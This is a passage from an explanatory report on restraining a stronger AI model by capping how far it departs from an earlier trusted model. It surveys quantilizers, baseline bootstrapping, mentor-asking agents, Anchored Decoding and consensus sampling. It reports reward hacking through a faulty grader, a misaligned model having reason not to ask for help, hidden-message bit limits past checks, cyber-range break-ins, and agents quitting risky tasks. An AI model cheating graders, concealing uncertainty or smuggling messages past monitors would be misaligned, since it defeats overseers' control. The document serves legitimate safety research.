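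*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where no mentor is available. The agent chooses between its trained policy and a safe fallback that earns nothing. It always uses the fallback when a situation is farther from its training than a limit, which is set in advance and is larger for longer runs. Within that limit, it follows its trained policy except in regions where results so far show that acting does harm. It can learn this way without a ruinous mistake if results worsen gradually as situations become less familiar and if situations arrive independently of one another. A sudden fraud would violate the assumption of gradual worsening.

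### Falling back on the earlier model

A company could also let the earlier model decide the unfamiliar cases. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method for improving an existing policy using only past data. The method counts how often the data contain each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Among the other actions, it gives all the remaining probability to the one with the best estimated results.

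In the earlier example of a supplier's price rise, suppose the company has hundreds of records of accepting, asking for a delay and asking for a discount, but only a few of longer contracts and threats to leave. The new policy would keep the old 4% and 1% for the two rare replies and put the other 95% on whichever common reply had worked best. A ratio cap, by contrast, restricts all five replies in the same way, however much the company knows about them.

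Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. But the guarantee requires a lot of data. For a 5-by-5 grid with four possible moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and total returns between −1 and 1, the formula they start from would require about 8 million recordings of every move in every square to limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence. In practice they treat this threshold as a setting to tune, and their method did better than its competitors in simulations, including in its worst runs.

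Later versions relax the method. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the policy can change a little even where data are thin. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that the method still works when the old policy has to be estimated from the record, as it would if that policy were the behavior of a group of people.

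Baseline bootstrapping follows the old policy in unfamiliar situations, whereas the pessimistic imitator and Plaut's agents ask someone. Copying the earlier model keeps the false tax agent's chance of access at that model's 2%, so the stronger model can't exploit the earlier model's uncertainty. But it also preserves any mistake the earlier model makes confidently.

In the service described earlier, copying the earlier model on the 50,000 unfamiliar tasks a day would still cause about 50 cases of harm a day on average. Asking a person instead could prevent most of these, if people make serious mistakes much less often than the earlier model's rate of one in 1,000 tasks.

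### Whether models notice that a situation is unfamiliar

Both asking and copying depend on spotting the unfamiliar tasks. If the service's detector missed one in ten, the stronger model would handle 5,000 unfamiliar tasks a day under its usual cap of 100. It could do harm in up to 500 of them, ten times as many cases as asking would prevent if detection were perfect.

The CoinRun agent, which ran past the moved coin to the wall, is a good test because its mistake looks competent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask an expert whenever its probability for its preferred move was unusually low. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But it asked repeatedly only after it had gone wrong, which would be too late if the mistake were paying a thief.

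In follow-up experiments from 2026, which Plaut summarizes, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Asking when confidence in the preferred move was low was again one of the two best methods. The other was asking at random at each step, which works because an agent that takes a long time is more likely to ask and also more likely to be lost. This method helps in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no damage. Established detectors, including one based on disagreement within an ensemble (several models trained for the same task), did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect.

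Results from language models are somewhat more hopeful. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability a model gave its chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often the answer was right. That probability still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it did so better in more capable models. A model might, for example, give its answer a probability of 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. This suggests that the earlier model's probabilities have some use, though an exam question is much more familiar than a new kind of fraud.

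In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The task instructions left out something important, and the simulator steered events toward harmful outcomes. One version of the prompt required the model to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows scores for six of the models with and without the quit instruction.

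| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to a "compulsion to act". They also think the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

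The experiment doesn't establish that the models recognized unfamiliar situations. Every task was risky by design, so a model that quit indiscriminately would also have looked safer. Plaut also notes that the safety wording might have helped even without the option to quit. A company would need to know how often the same prompt makes a model abandon ordinary invoices. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models would quit.

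### Practical objections

Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build a pessimistic imitator from a language model, and called for a major industry effort to produce one. Tracking every plausible hypothesis about a person takes far too much computation. An obvious shortcut is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. This is at least as cautious as averaging the same models, but the guarantee holds only if one of the models is right about the person. Five models trained on the same 50,000 tasks might all have learned to obey the finance director's email account rather than the director, and they would then agree with one another after a thief broke into the account. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every hypothesis that matters.

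People can also be slow to respond. Plaut proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback, until help arrives. This works better for a request for payroll access, which can wait until morning, than for a car in traffic. People can also be wrong, and all of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so a clerk who believes the false tax agent will pass her mistake on to the AI. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that if no nearly safe mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better not to use AI there.

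A stronger model with bad aims would have a reason not to ask. Plaut accepts this and presents his approach as part of training a cooperative agent, not as a way of catching an uncooperative one. A pessimistic reference policy is less vulnerable to this problem because the limit comes from a separate system and doesn't depend on the stronger model reporting its uncertainty. That system must still correctly assess a situation that the stronger model may have helped create.

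The cost of asking depends on the work. At five minutes each, the service's 50,000 unfamiliar tasks a day would take about 4,200 hours of staff time, or roughly \$210,000 at \$50 an hour. If detection worked, preventing 50 cases of harm at \$100,000 each would save \$5 million, far more than asking would cost. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also argues that a related agent, which pursues rewards instead of imitating, should eventually do modestly better than its mentor while asking less and less. But if a company bought the stronger model to renegotiate contracts, nearly every task would be unfamiliar at first, and its staff would be making most of the decisions themselves.

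## The case that the rule gives up what the stronger model is for

Companies often buy a stronger model for new kinds of work, and this is where the rule reduces the model's usefulness most. A ratio cap is tightest for actions the earlier model almost never took. Some of those actions are frauds or disasters, but others are good solutions that the earlier model was too weak to find. The cap limits both in the same way because it depends only on how rarely the earlier model took an action, not on why.

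### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because hardly any human would have chosen it. Google put the chance at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind could estimate this because AlphaGo's training had begun with a network that learned to predict the moves of human experts.

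If that network is the earlier model and AlphaGo is the stronger one, a cap of 100 on each move would have let AlphaGo play move 37 at most 1% of the time, however highly it rated the move. A cap of 100 on the whole game, in which AlphaGo makes about 100 moves, would have let it make each move only about 1.05 times as likely, on average, as the human-trained network did. Playing move 37 every time would take a cap of 10,000, which would also let a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the earlier model happen up to 1% of the time.

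The human network's low estimate was still useful, since most moves that experts almost never play are bad. AlphaGo used that network's probabilities to decide which moves to examine first, but a long enough search could override them. With a cap, the earlier model's probability for an action sets a fixed limit, and nothing the stronger model learns about the action can change it.

Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, according to Google, and it led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match. But rare actions are safer to try in Go, where a program can explore what follows a move before playing it and the worst outcome is a lost game. An office agent trying something unusual with the payment system has neither advantage. Move 37 is therefore better evidence that the rule prevents some good actions than that this loss outweighs the rule's benefits.

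### A few bits of choice

One way to measure the loss is by how much the stronger model gets to decide. A quantilizer that uses the best fraction $q$ of the trusted policy's actions does about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its plan in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. For a cap of 100, where $q = 1/100$, that is about 6.6 bits, less than the 8 bits a computer typically uses to store one letter.

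If we sample a long list of drafts from the earlier model and number them, about one in every $1/q$ will belong to the best fraction $q$, so the first of these will usually have a number not much larger than $1/q$. An optimizer that can output only a number can therefore match the quantilizer by using about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to identify that draft.

Suppose the trusted policy writes plans as random computer code, so that a plan $n$ bits long has a probability of about $2^{-n}$. The best $n$-bit plan alone then makes up about $2^{-n}$ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ can only pick plans that score at least as well. A language model doesn't write random code, but the same argument works if we define a plan's length as $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the earlier model. By that measure, Move 37 was 13.3 bits long, twice the 6.6 bits that a cap of 100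 provides.

On this account, a quantilizer is a powerful optimizer with a very narrow output. A narrow output can still be valuable. A doctor who chooses one of 100 treatments also supplies only 6.6 bits, and the choice can save a life. But the quantilizer's bits only select among finished drafts that already contain everything the earlier model knows, so they can't add anything missing from all of the drafts.

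*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers out of language models, argues that a quantilizer's power and danger increase together. Its trusted policy is a model prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. A single sample from that model is very unlikely to take over the world or solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because good people's plans seldom do either. Taking the best of many samples makes both more likely. The model might then imitate a more brilliant biologist than any now living, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The post adds that each extra bit of optimization doubles the number of samples needed, and that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computing power.

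One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score without imitating anyone, not to make language models safer. They are intended for cases where the trusted policy is actually safe and only mild selection is needed.

A higher cap raises the limit on harm by the same factor as the limit on everything else, so whether a given cap is worthwhile depends on how rare the useful actions are compared with the harmful ones. If the earlier model proposed a better contract once in 100 tasks and paid a bribe once in a trillion, a cap of 100 would allow the better contract every time and keep bribes to one in ten billion. If both had a chance of 1 in 10,000, no cap could allow the contract more often than the bribe. How much the rule gives up is therefore an empirical question that depends on how often earlier models already produce what their successors are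 valued for.

### Whether recent gains were already within reach

Researchers have studied this question most closely for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This method accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. If it only makes a model choose good answers it could already produce, limiting how far the model can move from the old one might sacrifice little ability.

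In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given many. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell.

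The original model would also have been quite likely to write the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, but loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, the distilled model they tested, which had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, beat its original at every number of attempts.

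*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning might get stuck. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward on it, so it gets no signal about what to change. As the title suggests, the proposed solution is a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the opposing view that training on small, solvable steps can build long chains of reasoning that the original model did not have. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the original model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. The same training can be described as only reweighting existing behavior,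 if one looks at single steps, or as creating a new ability, if one looks at whole solutions.

A cap of 9 on each step would allow all of this improvement, but a cap of 100 on the whole task, the version that limits harm over a task, would allow at most one success in 100 million.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in a 4-billion-parameter model's answers the gain from reinforcement learning arose. On 120 hard competition problems, training had raised the model's accuracy on single attempts from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the original and trained versions both reached about 61%. The researchers then had the original model write each answer, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word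 "Alright", as the trained one always did, was enough to recover 35%.

With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the original was not statistically clear. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim that training created solutions the original could never have found, and they call the question open. The papers they cite include *ProRL* (2025), whose title includes the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can reason about.

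On balance, the evidence suggests that short runs of this training mostly change how often a model does things it could already do. But the experiments used small open models and problems with one answer. They also compared each model with a further-trained version of itself. A company replacing its office agent would more likely move to a different, larger model, which is closer to the distillation case.

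### Penalties that stop both cheating and improvement

A model can gain reward by getting better at its task or by cheating, and a limit on its distance from an earlier model may hold back both. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found this with a KL penalty. The researchers trained a small language model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any testing function the model wrote that ran without an error, so a function that tested nothing could earn full marks.

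The table shows accuracy averaged over four system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) and the rate of cheating under the prompt used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the cheating but kept less than a fifth of the improvement. The exact share is uncertain because the full improvement was only 4.5 points and the unpenalized model's results had error margins of 2 to 6 points.

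The last row describes a method the researchers proposed. They trained the model under a prompt that told it to act as a programmer, and penalized drift only in its behavior under the default prompt. The model improved as much as it did without a penalty and still hardly ever cheated. This is encouraging, but the method isn't a milder form of the rule, because nothing limited what the model did under the programmer prompt. The researchers suspect that the penalty made cheating rare enough during training that the model was seldom rewarded for it. A stronger model that had already learned to cheat might behave differently.

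The test of an occupancy penalty in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* compared a safe reference policy, a good policy trained on the true goal and a cheating one trained on the flawed score. Let $J$ be a policy's flawed score and $D$ its distance from the safe policy. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ ranks policies by $J - \lambda D$. If the cheating policy is farther away than the good one, the good policy comes first only when

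$$\frac{J_{\text{cheat}} - J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{cheat}} - D_{\text{good}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{good}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{good}}}.$$

Suppose the safe, good and cheating policies score 10, 14 and 30, and the good policy is at a distance of 2 from the safe one. If the cheating policy is at a distance of 12, any penalty strength between 1.6 and 2 ranks the good policy first. If it is at a distance of 4, no strength does, because it would have to be both above 8 and below 2. The penalty can select the good policy only if the cheating policy is far enough from the safe one to offset its higher score.

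In one of the four simulated worlds, the agent earned a point per step for each diamond it delivered and lost one for each rock, but a switch could make rocks register as worth ten points. No penalty strength ranked the good policy first in any of the ten training runs, with any of the four comparison methods. In a world where the agent could take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor was absent, some strength worked in all ten runs with two of the methods and in four or five runs with the others. In the other two worlds, some strength worked in 0% to 60% of runs.

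This test is somewhat harsh because it ranked three fixed policies, whereas training under a penalty might settle on a fourth that improves a little and doesn't cheat. Laidlaw and colleagues got good results when they trained with a similar penalty, including in a version of the tomato-watering task that appears in both papers. Neither paper tested a ratio cap, which a high score can't outweigh.

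Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) say in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL penalty limits how much a model can learn and slows training, which helps explain why developers have been dropping it. Beyond the recipes Lambert listed, they name those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, which drop the penalty where a fixed rule checks the answers. They warn that dropping it makes cheating more likely when another model does the grading, and they propose a safeguard that doesn't hold the new model close to the old one.

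Yue and colleagues also left the penalty out of their main comparison of training methods. When they added a very small one, accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems in 128 attempts. So a penalty that holds a model closer to the original doesn't reliably preserve even the original's variety, though one might have expected it to.

### The gap between two generations

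The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared successive models on a task that the older one could not do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on its hardest simulated company network, which had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

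The models had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research. They formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168. The conditions favored the attackers, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

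If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the earlier model under a tight cap on whole tasks, its successors would probably have failed too. If a 15-hour run involved 1,000 decisions, a cap of 100 on the whole task would let the stronger model make each choice only about 0.5% more likely, on average, than the earlier model would. The rule would thus have blocked a dangerous skill without anyone having to list it or know it existed.

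The rule would have blocked useful skills in the same way. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault in the accounting software also forms hypotheses, runs experiments and repairs tools. A security team needs to find the same weaknesses as an attacker to fix them. The longer a task is, the closer a cap on the whole task comes to requiring the model to simply imitate the earlier one, and the ability to work alone for many hours is a large part of what the newer models offer. The company could let the model differ more from the earlier one at each step, but would then lose the protection against long plans made of ordinary steps.

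The older model's lack of successes doesn't prove that its chance of success was tiny. If its true success rate had been 20%, it would still have failed 12 attempts in a row about 7% of the time, and a cap of 5 could have allowed its successors to succeed every time. A much lower rate seems more likely for such a long task.

Other tests found a smaller gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. The averages that rose did so by a factor of 2 to 4.5, which is within a cap of 5, but they don't show whether the gain on each challenge was. The older model could have averaged 14% by solving every easy challenge occasionally, or by always solving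 a few and never solving the rest. In the second case, most of the newer model's progress would be on challenges where a cap would allow almost no success.

### What choosing among the earlier model's drafts can achieve

The main reply is that the earlier model's best work may be far better than its usual work. If the stronger model picks one of several drafts by the earlier model, it satisfies a ratio cap equal to the number of drafts. The table gives a rough estimate, based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, of how many of the 120 competition problems two untrained models would solve this way if the stronger model always recognized a correct answer.

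| Drafts, and therefore ratio cap | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 27.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 50.2% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 68.3% |
| *One attempt after reinforcement learning* | 19.8% | 28.3% |

Choosing from four drafts gives about the same result as all of the reinforcement learning. A cap of 256 allows roughly three times the single-attempt accuracy of the trained 4-billion-parameter model. For problems like these, the rule permits a large improvement at caps a company might accept.

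The cap needed for a given improvement depends heavily on how the stronger model uses its allowance. The method that replaced 4% of the tokens changed about 250 tokens in an average answer, each to one that the original model would have chosen at most half the time. The resulting text is therefore at least $2^{250}$ times as likely under this method as under the original model. No realistic cap on whole texts would permit that, yet the success rate only doubled. Choosing among complete drafts achieves the same doubling with a cap of 4.

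The table is optimistic in two respects. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the answer to each problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. However, when Yue and colleagues read an original model's correct answers to very hard problems from one year of the same competition, they found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. The stronger model also has to recognize the best draft. This is often easier than writing it, especially where a program can check the answer, but no test can show which of 100 letters will keep a supplier happy.

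Drafts also take computing power, though a smaller model's drafts need relatively little. The reader who defended quantilizers suggested training a student model on the selected drafts to produce similar work in one attempt. But the student would only approximate the selection, so the cap would no longer hold exactly.

Having the stronger model choose among the earlier model's drafts should work well for invoices, since at least one of ten drafts will nearly always be right. It may do little for contract negotiation. If the earlier model never generates the idea of trading a longer commitment for a share of the supplier's savings, the stronger model won't find it even among 256 drafts.

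## Whether the rule can be enforced on real models

Choosing among the earlier model's drafts satisfies a ratio cap, but it leaves all the writing to the earlier model. Three published methods let the stronger model shape the writing too, while limiting how far the result departs from a trusted model. They come from work on copied books, unusable molecules and messages hidden in pictures. All three need the exact probabilities that both models give to an output. A company that rents a model online may not be able to get these.

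### Blending two models token by token

Large language models can recite long passages from books in their training data, while a model that never saw a book is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it. In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak used this difference to define near access-freeness. A model meets the definition if, for every prompt, its probability distribution over possible texts stays within a distance $K$ of the distribution from a model that had no access to the protected work. If the distance is measured by KL divergence, this is a KL budget, and the model without access takes the place of the earlier model.

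He and colleagues enforce such a budget with their method, Anchored Decoding. At each token, the method looks for the probabilities closest to the larger model's that stay within the current allowance. Write $\pi_{\text{raw}}$ for the stronger model's probabilities before the rule applies. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)^{1-w}\; \pi_{\text{raw}}(a \mid h)^{w}.$$

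The weight $w$ lies between 0 (the earlier model alone) and 1 (the stronger model alone), and the software finds the largest value that the allowance permits.

Suppose the next token decides whether the office agent forwards a request for new bank details or changes the account itself. The earlier model forwards it 99.9% of the time and changes the account 0.1%. For the stronger model, left alone, these probabilities are reversed. With $w = 1/2$, the two options get $\sqrt{0.999 \times 0.001}$ and $\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999}$. Both are about 0.032, so after rescaling each has a 50% chance. This uses 2.76 nats. If the allowance is 1 nat, $w$ falls to about 0.41 and the chance of changing the account falls to 22%.

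He and colleagues also give a version with a worst-case guarantee. It multiplies all the stronger model's probabilities by a common factor and caps each at $e^k$ times the earlier model's probability, where $k$ is the allowance in nats. The table shows how often the agent would change the account under each version.

| Allowance at this token | Geometric mean (limits KL divergence) | Cut-off version (limits every ratio) |
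|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 22% | 0.27% |
| 2.76 nats | 50% | 1.6% |
| 6.9 nats | 99.9% | 99% |

In the experiments, carrying unused allowance over to later tokens worked better than a fixed limit at every token or one total limit for the whole text. Carrying it over is riskier for an agent, whose worst decision may take a single token. At 0.1 nats per token, 68 tokens on which the two models agree leave enough unused allowance for the stronger model to determine the 69th.

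The method can also start a text with a debt, which it subtracts from the budget. To set the debt, it calculates the logarithm of the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's for each token of the prompt, then averages the five largest values. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel that only the large model has memorized, the debt is large, and the small model writes the first part of the answer alone. With a debt of 3 nats and an allowance of 0.1 nats per token, it would write the first 30 tokens. This helps because copying tends to begin early in a text. A similar debt might make an office agent more careful with emails to which the two models assign very different probabilities, but a good forgery could get similar probabilities from both.

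He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 novels under copyright. Anchored Decoding removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the large model and the small one. One pair combined Meta's Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, with TinyComma, a small model the researchers trained themselves. At a setting that reached 75%, web searches supported 53% of the factual claims in this pair's short biographies, compared with 9% for TinyComma alone. The pair's fluency score was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for TinyComma.

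Llama and TinyComma together took about 1.1 times as long to write text as Llama alone. The slowdown was slight because TinyComma is very small and adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic. An earlier model half the size of its successor would add about 50%.

These results depend on recited passages being long and nearly every word in them being somewhat unlikely under the small model, which isn't true of many other harms. If the small model gives each of 100 tokens a 5% chance, the whole passage uses about 300 nats. The smallest budget in the token-level experiments was 20 nats for a text of up to 200 tokens, which would allow the passage at most about 7% of the time. The same budget would allow changing the bank account every time, because that uses only 6.9 nats.

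He and colleagues also warn that the method may suppress rare facts. The large model gives an obscure fact a much higher probability than the small one does, just as it does with a memorized sentence, so the calculation treats both the same way. Using a small model closer in ability to the large one should reduce this problem.

### Setting the cap from past records

Anchored Decoding lets the user choose the size of the budget, whereas Prinster and colleagues calculate the cap from the trusted policy's record. They use a conformal method, one of a group of statistical techniques that set a threshold from past cases. The threshold keeps the error rate in new cases below a chosen level, provided the new cases come from the same source.

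Let $\ell$ be the harm an action does, such as 1 for a mistaken payment and 0 for a correct one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\,\ell\right].$$

The average harm under the new policy equals a weighted average of the harm in the old records, where each record's weight is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the earlier model made 10,000 payments, 100 of them mistaken. Under a proposed cap, the stronger model would be half as likely to make 60 of those mistakes and three times as likely to make the other 40. The weighted total is $60 \times 0.5 + 40 \times 3 = 150$ mistakes, or 1.5% of payments, and the company can calculate this estimate before the stronger model makes any payments.

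If a company estimated the harm under many caps and picked the loosest one that looked acceptable, it would tend to pick a cap whose estimate was too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore add an imaginary record with the worst possible harm and the largest weight that any action could have. They also start from the tightest cap and loosen it step by step until a cap fails the test, then use the last one that passed. If the largest weight in the example were 10, the estimate would rise to $160/10{,}010$, or 1.6%, and the cap would pass if the company tolerates 2%. If the largest weight were 500, the estimate would be 6.2% and the cap would fail.

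Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is then at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate the company tolerates, $B$ is the greatest harm one action can do, and $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the chosen cap if one record were replaced by another. If $\alpha$ is 2%, $B$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the guarantee is just under 3%. The exact weights take too much computation when the records come from several rounds of policies, so the experiments use approximations, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

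The system enforces the cap by rejection sampling, drawing and discarding actions as described earlier. Suppose the earlier model changes the bank account once in 1,000 times, the stronger model would do so half the time, and the calculated limit is 10. The system draws an action from the stronger model. If the action is to forward the request, the system always keeps it. If the action is to change the account, the system keeps it only 2% of the time and otherwise draws again. It needs about two draws per action and ends up changing the account about 2% of the time. That is nearly 20 times the earlier model's rate, although the limit was 10, because the probabilities left after discarding are scaled up to add up to 1. The calibration accounts for this, but a company that set the limit by hand could easily overlook it.

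The three main tests covered very different tasks. One used a related method that filters claims instead of restraining a policy. The method removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions and held the share of false claims among the rest at or below the chosen level. It retained at least as many true claims as the competing methods did.

In the second test, a program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, one of them on robot arm movements, and some choices counted as violations. The method held violations to the chosen limit of 20% while the program's predictions improved. In the third test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simulated molecule design task. Without a cap on invalid proposals, more than 80% were soon invalid. With a cap that allowed somewhat more than 60% to be invalid, the model found slightly better sequences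 than without one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

That last result is encouraging for the rule because the cap improved performance. But a company that tolerates serious harm in one task in 10,000 needs a far stricter limit than 20% or 60%.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over both tasks and the records the company might have collected, so an unlucky set of records can lead to a cap that is too loose. Seldonian algorithms, an older approach, limit the chance of ending up with an unsafe policy. They can only approve a policy or decline to approve it, whereas Prinster and colleagues' method can make an unsafe model usable by restraining it. The company has to recalibrate if the mix of tasks changes, and Prinster and colleagues point to statistical monitoring that can detect such changes.

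### Requiring both models to agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir) addresses harm that can't be detected by inspecting the output. For example, a model could hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture. But that model would give that exact picture a much higher probability than safe models would. The method therefore compares the probabilities that several models give an output, and is less likely to release it the more they disagree.

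With two models, it picks one at random, draws an output $y$ from it, and releases $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\min\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y),\, \pi_{\text{raw}}(y)\big)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y) + \pi_{\text{raw}}(y)\big)}.$$

Otherwise it tries again, up to $R$ times, and then abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the safer model's risk, even if nobody knows which model is safer.

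The supplier's price rise shows what this does to the stronger model's ideas.

| Reply | Earlier model | Stronger model | Smaller of the two | Consensus sampling, when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ask for a delay | 25% | 9% | 9% | 36% |
| Ask for a discount | 10% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Offer a longer contract | 4% | 69% | 4% | 16% |
| Threaten to leave | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

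The smaller probabilities add up to 25%, which is the overlap between the models and also the chance that one attempt produces an answer. The system therefore abstains 75% of the time with one attempt and about 6% of the time with ten. More attempts reduce abstention and loosen the guarantee, but they don't change the mix of answers. The longer contract, which the stronger model prefers, stays at 16% of answers, whereas a quantilizer with a cap of 10 would offer it 40% of the time. Consensus sampling limits the stronger model more because a reply needs support from both models.

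A malicious stronger model could make the system useless but not dangerous. If it put nearly all its probability on replies that the earlier model would never give, the system would have to abstain.

Honest models can cause the same problem when they write long texts. If the stronger model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the earlier model never would, their overlap over 500 tokens is at most 0.7%. To answer even half the time, the system would need at least 105 attempts, which would raise the limit on risk to 105 times the safer model's rate. The paper acknowledges that language models may overlap very little on long texts, even when developers trained them in the same way, but predicts more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula.

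One of the paper's suggestions is close to the rule. Large models would write short hints, and a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything would write the answer. In the office, the stronger model could suggest offering a longer contract, and the earlier model could draft the letter. The hint might give the earlier model an idea it would never have had, but harmful ideas would also get through unless the earlier model ignored them.

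The method also limits hidden messages. An attacker who controls the unsafe models can pass on at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits with ten attempts ($R = 10$). The limit applies to each answer separately, so over 50,000 tasks the attacker could pass on up to about 173,000 bits, enough for a document of some 3,500 words.

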